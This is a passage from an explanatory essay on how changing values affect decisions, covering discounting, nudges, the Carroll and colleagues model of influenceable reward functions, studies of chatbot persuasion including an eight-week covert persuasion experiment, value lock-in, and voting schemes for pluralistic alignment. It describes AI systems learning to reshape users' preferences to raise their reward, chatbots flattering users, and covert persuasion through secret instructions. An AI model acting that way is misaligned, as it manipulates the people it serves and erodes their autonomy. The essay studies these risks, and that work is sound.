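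Suppose someone gives full weight to a treat today, half weight to one tomorrow and 40 per cent weight to one the day after. They have a ticket for a treat worth 10 on Tuesday, and could swap it for one worth 15 on Wednesday. On Monday the Tuesday treat is worth 5 to them and the Wednesday treat is worth 6, so they pay a small fee to swap. On Tuesday the values are 10 and 7.5, so they pay another fee to swap back. They end up with the ticket they started with and less money.

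*Exponential* discounting, which reduces weight by the same proportion for each day of delay, avoids this reversal. Many economists therefore regard it as the only rational way to discount, though Callender disputes that in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*. But connections between selves are unlikely to fade at a constant rate. For example, Aneri might change a lot in her first year with the police and hardly at all in the next ten.

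Ahmed directs his argument at Parfit, but it also matters for Pettigrew, who uses similar connections to set his weights. If each self favours the selves closest to it, Tom at 24 might pay for a commitment that Tom at 34 would pay to cancel. Pettigrew denies that being open to exploitation makes a person irrational. His view of persons gives him some support, because it makes Tom's selves like a town's successive councils. If a new council pays to cancel its predecessor's contract, the town loses money twice, but neither council need have been irrational. Someone who thinks of Tom as a single person will find this less reassuring, because the same Tom pays both fees.

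### How far selves are like people

The comparison between selves and people works best for conflicts of value. Aneri's selves disagree, but it may be that none of them is mistaken, and there is no neutral standard for how much each should count. As in the town, letting one of them decide everything seems unfair, and averaging requires comparisons and weights that people can dispute.

Aneri's later self lacks the power that Ruth, Daniel and Ines have over one another. They can bargain, threaten to leave or vote each other down. The later self can't do anything until the decision is over, and by then the present self is gone, so the later self's only protection is the present self's sense of obligation.

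People also seem freer to sacrifice their own future than somebody else's. Aneri may take a dull job at 25 so she can retire early, and most people would say the loss and the gain are both hers. If the town made Daniel do dull work so Ines could retire early, he would have a serious complaint. Parfit's view weakens this contrast, because a distant self with few connections to the present one begins to look like another person. Neglecting one's old age would then be more like neglecting somebody else and less like a private choice.

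When a town makes a decision, people who already hold the values that others may come to hold can take part. Tom's parents already care about worship in the way he suspects he will, and they can speak and vote at the meeting about the schoolhouse. Aneri is deciding alone, so she has to imagine the police officer she might become.

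## Decision-makers that influence the values they serve

Because Aneri chooses for herself, nobody else gains if her values change. But a town council or an AI system that chooses for other people can sometimes change what they want and then supply it.

Suppose residents will grade the council in a survey after the schoolhouse reopens. The council could pay for a good conversion, or it could pay for a cheap one and spend a little on a campaign to convince people that bare walls are dignified. If the campaign works, residents will be sincerely satisfied and the council will get the same grade for less money. The council therefore has an *influence incentive*, a reason to change people's preferences so that it scores better on its objective. A system that learns by trial and error to raise its ratings may learn to influence people in this way without anyone planning it.

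"Satisfy people's preferences" could then mean the preferences people had before the campaign, those they have after it, or those they would have had without it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made her first request.

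### Wanting what is available

People's preferences can also shift to fit their circumstances without anyone intending it. The philosopher Jon Elster called these *adaptive preferences* in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Ines might stop wanting a concert hall after the town has rejected one three times. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want what one can have, because the fox doesn't choose to change his mind.

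Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. By that test, a fox that has decided the grapes it can't reach are sour loses nothing when someone fences them off, and a council could meet the test by keeping residents' hopes low.

But some adaptive preferences seem healthy. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love chess has not obviously made a mistake. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended many such preferences on the grounds that people can endorse them on reflection. If subjectivism is true, the new preference can't be objectively wrong, so any objection has to be about how it arose or whether the person endorses it. It may help to ask whether the old desire would return if the lost option did. If Ines's longing returned as soon as the town offered her a hall, she had probably only given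 up hope.

### Approval after the fact

A *nudge* changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) interprets this test to mean that people must be glad of the nudge afterwards under ideal conditions, with time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and no irrational ways of thinking.

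The test depends on what counts as irrational. Suppose a government nudges someone to raise their monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether the person would approve under ideal conditions may depend on whether those conditions remove their lack of concern for their retired self. Pettigrew thinks the government should nearly always use the person's own account of rationality.

L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself raised a different problem, which is that a nudge can pass the test by changing the person who judges it. Pettigrew illustrates this with two people deciding whether to adopt a child. Each scores life with a child and life without one, before adopting and again afterwards. Neither person's scores change if they stay child-free.

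| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The happy parent would rather not adopt but would be delighted afterwards, so a nudge to adopt passes the original test. Requiring approval both before and after would block this nudge. But it would allow a nudge to adopt in the second case, where the person prefers parenthood at both times, even though adopting would leave them with a life they score at 12 instead of one they score at 120.

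Pettigrew still requires approval at both times but applies this test to a weighted average of the person's successive selves. If the present self has a weight of 3/4, parenthood scores 38 for the happy parent and staying child-free scores 12. For the unhappy parent, parenthood scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120. The test now allows the first nudge and forbids the second.

This handles the unhappy parent well, but the other result is less comfortable. The later self's score is so high that the average favours adopting whenever that self has a weight above 1/30. Pettigrew thinks people generally owe their other selves some weight, so refusing to adopt would be hard to justify. A government that could make people ecstatic about parenthood could then largely ignore what they wanted beforehand.

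### A model of changing rewards

AI researchers often describe a decision problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system takes an action, the world changes and the system receives a reward. Its *policy* specifies what to do in each situation, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. The system's *horizon* is the number of steps it considers.

The standard version has a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it change along with the person. Their model has five parts:

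- *S*, the possible states of the outside world;
- Θ, the person's possible *cognitive states*, which include preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their evaluations;
- *A*, the actions available to the AI;
- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of each next state of the world and the person, given the current ones and the AI's action;
- *R*(θ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), the reward for that step as the person would judge it in cognitive state θ.

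The θ in the last line does not have to be the person's state at that step. Alice can judge tonight's fast food as she is now, as she was last month or as she will be next year. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best according to every state the person could reach. The designer then has to choose which states to use when judging policies.

They define a policy as influencing someone if, compared with doing nothing, it changes how that person's cognitive state is likely to develop. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best for that objective influences the person. These definitions cover influence as a side effect as well as deliberate attempts to influence.

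In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. His rewards for each step are:

| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| As judged by the original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| As judged by the influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up rewards as Bob judges them at the time. The first act of influence gets a reward of −100 because the original Bob judges it, and each later one gets 100 because the influenced Bob judges it. Over *H* steps, constant influence totals 100*H* − 200, while leaving him alone totals 10*H*.

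| Steps | Leave Bob alone | Influence him throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence therefore yields more total reward at any horizon longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where the change is predictable and irreversible. If influence eventually leads to a higher average reward per step than any policy without it, then it is optimal at a long enough horizon. This is because any reward lost in changing the person is lost only once, while the gain keeps accumulating.

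Many people would go by Bob's judgments from before he was influenced. But suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has started. Many people would go by her later judgments, even though the numbers are the same as in Bob's case.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose judgment counts, and find that each has a serious flaw.

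| Objective | Who judges each step | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that step | Influences Bob if there are at least three steps |
| Final | The person at the end | Influences Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | Can still push people into lives they will hate |
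| Constrained real-time | The person at that step, but the AI may not alter how they change | Rules out helpful influence |
| Myopic | The person at that step, with no regard to later steps | Chooses clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person that the designer considers correct | Requires a judgment about which version that is |
| Unanimous | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

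The real-time and final objectives both reward the system for making people easy to please. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time objective, because users click on what they want at that moment. Training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished responses resembles the final objective, and this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

The real-time objective can override a preference that a person holds both before and after being influenced. Suppose someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, but after influence would score them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer being left alone. But over two steps, influence followed by inaction earns 0 + 25 = 25, while inaction throughout earns 5 + 5 = 10. As with Aneri's police self, the result depends on where zero is set on the later self's scale.

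The initial objective seems safer because a system gains nothing by pleasing a later self, but it can hold people to views they would otherwise have outgrown, a small-scale form of *value lock-in*. A therapy chatbot that learned its user's preferences on the first day might keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the user endorsed then. The initial objective can also change people against their later wishes. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there because that is what he originally wanted.

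Using the judgments Derek would have had without the AI doesn't help, because without it he would have stayed ambitious and never found out. Forbidding any change to his natural development protects him, but it would also forbid a tutor from helping a student enjoy mathematics sooner than she otherwise would.

A myopic system can't plan a long campaign of influence, but it can still influence people in ways that raise its immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and leaves the user disillusioned later, an effect that only a system with a longer horizon would take into account. Lengthening the horizon can remove the incentive for clickbait but create one for encouraging addiction. It is also hard to tell whether a system is myopic. If a video site picks each video by predicted viewing time for the whole session and keeps retraining on the results, its choices can converge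 on those of a long-term planner.

The privileged objective works well if the designer picks the right version of the person, but a designer who thinks no set of values has special authority can't make that choice. Even a good choice may not be enough, because pursuing what the chosen version wants can turn the person into someone else, as it did with Derek.

These toy examples show that a designer could know exactly what people want, and how that will change, and still not know what to optimise. They don't show how often real systems would behave like those in the examples.

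### Why unanimity can leave only inaction

The eighth objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows a policy only if every possible self considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it excludes any that could be improved for one self without making it worse for any other. The selves' scores don't need a common scale, because each self compares policies only by its own scores.

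The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But the rule doesn't determine which one, so an arbitrary choice by the AI could decide who Taylor becomes.

Each time the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory instead of leaving him alone, the plan's value rises by 200 under the influenced Bob's scores and falls by 110 under the original Bob's. The original Bob can veto anything worse than inaction, so the only policy that passes is never to influence him. That seems right for Bob, but the same rule forbids the AI trainer from ever nudging Diana.

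The problem grows with the number of possible selves. A policy fails if nine of them love it but a tenth slightly prefers inaction, even if the tenth would exist only after an unlikely series of events. Because the rule counts every self that the AI could bring about, making a system more persuasive can only add possible objectors. The rule might therefore most restrict the systems that are best able to help people change.

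Inaction has this special status because it is the rule's fallback, much as "no rule" was the fallback in Gaus's test for laws. But it isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing. A news feed has to show its stories in some order, and any order may affect what readers come to care about.

### How much current AI persuades people

Whether influence incentives matter in practice depends partly on how easily AI systems can change people. AI systems are good at changing people's views in conversations designed to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In another experiment, described in Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, about six minutes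 with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters almost four points toward her. A pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters more than two points toward him.

These studies put people into persuasive conversations they might never have had otherwise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

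| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect on the main scale was small but statistically significant, while the one-point shift in support was too small to distinguish from zero.

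The covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open one partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's version of the site. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered it. But among users who did encounter the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The relevant passages were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

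Timing may explain some of the remaining gap between the open and covert effects. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, when it was presumably strongest. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose chatbot had a chance to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, the effect of a directed conversation fell from 0.168 to 0.101 over three weeks. The effect of an open conversation about basic income might fade similarly, but it would have to fade a great deal to match the covert effect.

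Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than other users rated theirs and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise the subject more often or argue harder, and more users might then notice.

This is reassuring about one kind of manipulation, in which a company adds a secret instruction to a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about influence incentives, because Velez and colleagues told their chatbot what to argue and to be restrained about it. A system rewarded in training for changing people could settle on whichever topics, users and methods worked best, and no experiment with a fixed instruction can show how much influence such a system would have.

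### From opinions to values

A chatbot can change someone's opinion about basic income by changing their beliefs about its effects, without changing their values. Only one of the three questions in the experiment, whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, was close to being about values, and even that answer could depend on beliefs about the consequences.

Two smaller experiments come closer to measuring values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from overall consequences. People moved towards their chatbot's approach, and two weeks later the two groups still differed by about half a standard deviation on rules and nearly three quarters on consequences. In a second experiment, such shifts carried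 over to people's views on contested policies.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view of acts that a participant had rated below 5 and a more lenient view of those rated above 5. When it argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 two weeks later. Views about how severely to punish people changed much less consistently.

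Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot pushed ratings in the same direction. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this tendency as an explanation for the change in ratings, and ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed stable.

Both experiments retested people on the cases they had discussed. Someone who remembers a good argument about nepotism may rate nepotism differently without caring any more or less about fairness in general. Two weeks is also a short time for testing a value revision, which has to last. The results suggest that chatbots can change how people reason about moral questions, but they don't yet show that a chatbot can turn someone like Ines into someone like Ruth.

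### What could make influence legitimate

If no set of values has special authority, neither Bob's later approval nor his earlier objection can settle whether the AI wronged him. We can instead look at how his values changed and who caused the change.

Some liberals hold that people are autonomous if they endorse their aims after reflecting on them and on how they acquired them. Pettigrew points out that someone whom the government nudged into parenthood might well pass this test. He still thinks the nudge is wrong if the person's preferences were unsettled and they would have decided against parenthood, because governments and others with great power over people's lives should not shape their aims. He compares such a nudge to party propaganda in schools. He is more willing to allow a nudge towards aims that people would have chosen if they had thought about it. On this view, Tom's mother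 may try to interest him in the church, but a company whose chatbot talks to millions of people should be much more careful.

Another reason for suspicion is an influence incentive, which a decision-maker has when it benefits from changing people's values in a particular direction. A video site that profits from easily pleased viewers has one, whereas a good tutor does her job equally well whichever side of a question her student ends up on. But a stake alone can't disqualify someone from trying to persuade others. Ruth gains a supporter if Tom converts, and nobody thinks she must keep quiet for that reason. Tom knows what she wants and can ask Daniel for the other side.

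That suggests requiring influence to be open, so that people can examine the arguments and look for replies. But a ban on secret persuasion would still allow the more powerful kind, since the effect Velez and colleagues measured was about ten times larger when the persuasion was open. Openness also does little good if the arguments are false. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes experiments with almost 77,000 people in the UK, in which chatbots persuaded best when they filled their arguments with facts and evidence, but the information tended to be less accurate the more of it they included.

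People can also ask in advance to be influenced. Alice did this when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests, and a student does it when she hires a tutor because she would like to enjoy mathematics. Such consent justifies more influence than a stranger's guess that someone will be glad of the change. But it should probably expire, because otherwise Alice could bind herself for life to a diet she chose in one anxious week.

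None of these conditions depends on which values a person ends up with, but they aren't neutral, because they assume that people should be able to see what is influencing them and resist it. Joseph may think that saving Tom's soul matters far more than that, and might be willing to frighten him into church with invented stories. The town could object to Joseph's methods and still let Ruth invite Tom to a service, even though she and Joseph both want him to attend the same church.

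## Following a population whose values change

Even if nobody tries to influence the residents, their values will probably shift during the thirty-year conversion. A council can respond by holding another vote, but an AI system that learned people's values only during training will keep acting on those values until somebody updates it.

### Value lock-in

*Value lock-in* occurs when the values held at one time become entrenched, so that later revisions no longer affect decisions. The entry *Value lock-in* on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism, uses the term more narrowly, for a state in which nobody can alter the values that determine the long-term future. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that events with extremely persistent effects are fairly likely within our lifetimes, and gives institutions enforced by advanced AI as an example.

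Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines a less extreme case in which the researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 for an early AI workshop had built AI, given it their own values and seen it spread as widely as today's chatbots. Many people would now find those values repressive, but the system would still be shaping their lives. Its developers could retrain it, but they might keep putting it off because retraining is expensive.

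Lock-in could also happen to a system that developers update constantly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who each estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and also consult an AI. The AI combines what everybody tells it into one estimate and reports it back. People treat this estimate as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they said, so they count their own views twice. The group settles on a false answer whenever *n*λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, where *n* is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust level of 1 means trusting somebody else's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough.

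This is a model of factual beliefs. If subjectivism is true, the group has no independently correct value to miss, but a similar loop might still make people surer of whatever most of them already valued. Qiu and colleagues also examined real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, although it rose in other cases. People may have started using the models for different tasks, so this is only indirect evidence about their values.

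### Revision, replacement and noise

Suppose that 30 of the town's 100 voters want a chapel, and that ten years later 50 do. Twenty concertgoers may have become religious, or they may have moved away and sold their houses to churchgoers. A survey would give the same result either way. But the converts would be glad of a chapel, while the people who left never changed their minds and may have left because the town had stopped considering their views.

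A survey can also miss change entirely. If twenty concertgoers became churchgoers and twenty churchgoers became concertgoers, the totals would stay the same even though forty people had changed their values.

Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, note that AI systems could affect who belongs to a population as well as what its members want. Since a less diverse population may be easier to satisfy, an AI system could have an incentive to influence both.

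Some apparent changes are noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described the patients by eight features, such as the years of life each would gain, how many children depended on them and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, including six that came up twice in every session. The main analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks.

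On average, people changed their answers to the repeated cases 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when a case involved more trade-offs. Some seemed to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others changed in no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. They think it should follow a change that comes from reflection but ignore one that comes from tiredness. A record of choices doesn't show what caused a change, so a system that updated after every session would probably follow moods as well as values.

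### The order of aggregation

A council that wants to respect people over time has to combine answers both across people and across times, and the result can depend on which it does first. Suppose it asks three residents what they want in each decade of the building's life.

| | First decade | Second decade | Third decade | Most frequent choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Hall | Hall | Chapel | Hall |
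| Ines | Hall | Hall | Chapel | Hall |
| Ruth | Chapel | Chapel | Chapel | Chapel |

If the council first finds each resident's most frequent choice and then takes a majority of residents, the hall wins by two to one. If it pools all nine answers, the chapel wins by five to four. The results differ because majority voting ignores margins. Ruth chose the chapel all three times, but under the first method her three choices count for no more than Tom's two for the hall.

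The council could instead find the majority in each decade and then take a majority of decades. Here that also favours the hall. If Ines had answered hall, chapel, hall, her most frequent choice would still be the hall, so starting with each person's most frequent choice would still favour the hall. But starting with each decade's majority would favour the chapel, which would have a majority in the second and third decades.

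Adding up scores avoids this problem, because a total is the same in any order, but it needs a scale that is common across people and across times in each person's life. Without one, the council has to decide whether to count people or moments in their lives. Counting moments fits Pettigrew's view of a person as a series of selves, while counting whole people fits the ordinary view that Tom is one resident with one vote. But if the council counted whole people here, it would oddly choose the hall because of what two residents used to want, even though all three want the chapel by the third decade.

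### Serving different people at different times

The order matters less if the council can decide again each decade, since nobody then has to win or lose for good. Klassen and colleagues use the term *temporal pluralism* for a system that reflects different people's values at different times. They propose judging such a system with three components:

- a *status function*, which gives each person a number for how well things have gone for them so far;
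- an *extended aggregation function*, which combines those numbers across people and times into one score;
- a *filter*, which selects the moments that count.

In their example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends who often eat together. Each friend's status is how often they have eaten at their preferred kind of restaurant. The filter selects every tenth dinner, and the aggregation function is the Nash product of all the friends' statuses at those dinners.

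Suppose three friends prefer French food and two prefer Indian, and they have ten dinners together. Six French dinners and four Indian ones would score 6 × 6 × 6 × 4 × 4 = 3,456. Five of each would score 3,125, seven French and three Indian would score 3,087, and ten French would score zero. The best split is proportional to the sizes of the two groups.

The filter affects how long people can be left waiting. Over twenty dinners, the assistant might book ten French restaurants in a row, then two French and eight Indian. Everyone would end up with the same totals as under a steady split, so evaluating only at the end would rate the two plans equally. Checking after the tenth dinner gives the uneven plan a score of zero. But checking after every dinner would be too strict, because every plan leaves somebody with a status of zero after the first dinner and would therefore fail.

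Klassen and colleagues multiply the numbers as if each friend at each checkpoint were a separate person, but they mention that one could combine each friend's numbers first. Suppose two friends have two options over two years. They can take turns, which makes the years worth 9 and 1 to one friend and 1 and 9 to the other, or they can compromise, which makes every year worth 4 to both.

| | Multiply all four numbers | Add each friend's years, then multiply |
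|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 81 | 100 |
| Compromise | 256 | 64 |

Taking turns is better only if a good year can make up for a bad one. That assumption seems reasonable for restaurants but less so for the night shelter, because a warm bed next winter does little for someone sleeping outdoors this winter.

### Voting with a memory

Klassen and colleagues' score evaluates a series of decisions, but a group also needs a way to make the next one. Lackner (2020), in *Perpetual Voting*, proposes voting rules that take account of who won before. In each round, people approve one or more options, and the option with the most weight behind it wins. Under one of these rules, a person's weight is 1 divided by one more than the number of rounds they have won. Applied to the five friends, it works like this:

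| Dinner | Weight for French | Weight for Indian | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | French |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Indian |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | French |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | French, by a tie-break |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | Indian |

The majority chooses three dinners out of five and the minority chooses two. The town can apply the rule without knowing what anyone will want in future, and the options can change from round to round, so the town could use it for a series of unrelated decisions.

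Lackner tests eight such rules against three conditions:

- If preferences never change and everyone approves just one option, each group wins in proportion to its size.
- Unanimous decisions don't affect the others, so nobody can gain by filling the agenda with easy questions.
- There is a limit to how many rounds in a row anyone can lose.

Only one rule, Perpetual Consensus, meets all three, and its weights are fairly complicated. Lackner and Maly (2021) looked for simpler rules in *Perpetual Voting* and showed that rules which count only wins, or only losses, can meet at most one of the conditions. For example, under a rule that counts only wins, someone who has won many rounds may then lose for an arbitrarily long time. Another simple rule adds 1 to a person's weight after each loss and resets it to 1 after a win. With five voters, this guarantees that nobody loses eight times in a row,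 but it isn't proportional.

No rule can promise everyone a full share. Suppose eight people must make three yes-or-no decisions as a group, and each person has a different combination of answers. Whatever the group decides, one member disagrees with all three decisions, even though half the group shares that member's view on each one.

These weights belong to people rather than values, which matters when values change. Suppose Tom has been on the winning side nine times as a concertgoer, so his weight is one tenth. If he converts, the chapel's supporters gain only a tenth of a vote. If he moves away instead and a churchgoer with no record of wins moves in, they gain a full vote. The town's values change in the same way in both cases, but the newcomer has ten times the effect on the next decision. Lackner leaves open how to treat people who join late. Someone who thinks of Tom as one person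 may say he has already had his share of wins. On Pettigrew's view, his churchgoing self could complain that its vote counts for less because of victories it never wanted.

Perpetual voting also rewards some dishonest voting. Someone who is sure that their preferred option will win can vote against it, still get it, and keep their weight for the next round. Lackner also warns that including everyone may not be desirable in high-stakes politics, particularly where some people hold extreme and harmful views. If Joseph were guaranteed to win sometimes, Daniel could lose his vote in some rounds.

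### Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment

An AI system may make too many decisions for people to vote on each one. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) describes prototypes in which models predict people's preferences and vote on their behalf, for example about kidney exchanges and food donations. Such models go out of date as people change, and Freedman proposes a cheap way to refresh them. The method has three stages:

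1. *Model individuals.* Many people compare pairs of answers. From these comparisons, the system learns a small set of *reward bases*, which score answers along the dimensions on which people's preferences differ. It also learns how much weight each person gives to each basis.
2. *Vote.* When a question arrives, a language model writes several possible answers. A jury of personal models ranks them and a voting rule picks the winner.
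3. *Update the jury.* Later, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The system keeps the bases fixed, works out the new participants' weights and adds them to the pool of jurors.

A juror's score for an answer is a weighted sum. If a juror gives care a weight of 1.2 and purity a weight of −0.6, an answer that scores 2 on care and −1 on purity gets 2.4 + 0.6 = 3. The system can add a new juror by estimating only a few such weights from a few comparisons, without retraining the language model. Anyone with access to the votes can check how each juror ranked the answers and how the rule combined the rankings.

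Freedman then considers how far such a jury could fall behind. At each time step, developers recruit new jurors and keep only those from the last ω steps. The *tracking error* is the distance between the jury's values and the population's current values. It measures how far, on average, one would have to move people's values to turn one group into the other. Freedman proves that:

tracking error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

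Estimation error arises because the system infers each juror's values imperfectly, and sampling error because a limited jury doesn't perfectly represent the people it comes from. The last term is *staleness*. If the population's values move by at most δ per step, jurors recruited *j* steps ago are at most *j*δ out of date. Equal numbers of jurors were recruited 0, 1, 2, …, ω − 1 steps ago, so the average juror was recruited (ω − 1)/2 steps ago.

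For example, if δ is 0.02 and the jury covers five steps, the average age is 2 steps and staleness adds at most 0.04. A jury drawn only from the latest step would have no staleness, but it would be a fifth of the size and so probably less representative. It would also be more exposed to passing moods.

The bound measures values only as far as the original bases can represent them. If the town came to care about insect suffering and no basis captured this, the jury could seem fully up to date and still miss the change. Developers would then have locked in the dimensions along which values can vary, even though they kept updating the weights.

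Freedman also points out that the model doesn't distinguish between people changing their values and people being replaced by others. If forty residents switched views, with equal numbers going each way, the model would show no change.

### What the simulated juries chose

Nobody has preference data from the future, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. The bases were six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the weights by hand for two groups in each of three centuries. The average weight on equality, for instance, was −1.0 for sixteenth-century traditionalists and 1.2 for twenty-first-century progressives.

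The system estimated each simulated person's weights from 20 comparisons that person made. The estimated weights ranked 86 to 91 per cent of pairs of answers in the same order as the true weights.

Juries of 30 then ranked ten answers to each of three questions. The questions were whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men, whether marriage should be a lifelong union with the husband as head of the household, and whether the state should try and punish people accused of witchcraft. Some juries came from a single century, and others had ten members from each. Freedman drew each kind of jury 200 times and recorded the most frequent winner under four voting rules:

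- plurality, which counts first choices;
- the Borda count;
- instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices;
- Copeland's method, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests.

All four rules chose the same winner in 7 of the 9 single-century cases but only 1 of the 3 mixed cases. Freedman suggests that the choice of rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse. However, agreement between the rules did not correspond to how similar the jurors were. The numbers below are average correlations between jurors' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

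| Jury | Women's rights | Marriage | Witchcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 0.74, rules agree | 0.73, rules agree | 0.85, rules agree |
| 20th century | 0.08, rules agree | 0.09, rules agree | 0.08, rules agree |
| 21st century | 0.50, rules agree | 0.49, rules differ | 0.40, rules differ |
| Mixed | 0.04, rules differ | 0.01, rules differ | 0.06, rules agree |

The rules differed for twenty-first-century juries but never for twentieth-century ones, even though twenty-first-century jurors were much more alike. Twentieth-century jurors disagreed with each other almost as much as mixed jurors did.

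One reason may be that a divided jury can still have an obvious compromise. On women's rights, the twentieth-century juries chose an answer that praised women's war work and favoured extending the vote in orderly, lawful steps. With the average weights Freedman set, this is the liberals' favourite answer and the traditionalists' joint second. If so, whether the choice of rule matters may depend less on how much people disagree than on whether someone has proposed an answer both sides can accept. Twelve cases are too few to be sure. The rules also agree only on the most frequent winner, which on witchcraft won just 57 per cent of the twentieth-century draws under two of the rules.

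The weights were set by hand, so the results show how the method behaves, not what people in any century valued. Freedman acknowledges that the winner for a fairly uniform jury "largely follows by construction". The simulation can also be far from history. On the witchcraft question, the twentieth-century juries chose an answer saying that rulers have a duty to punish witches, because the simulated jurors had values but no beliefs about whether witchcraft was real. People in that century may well have cared about loyalty and authority, but few of those who did would have wanted witch trials, because few believed in witches.

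### Respect or conformity

A system that tracked values perfectly might still not respect the people who held them. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew gives a more sinister version of the nudge towards adoption, in which the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on someone firmly against adopting. The person adopts and, when the government later reveals its methods, is happy about what it did, but the methods still seem incompatible with the person's autonomy. Pettigrew presents this as an open problem for liberals who want people to direct their own lives.

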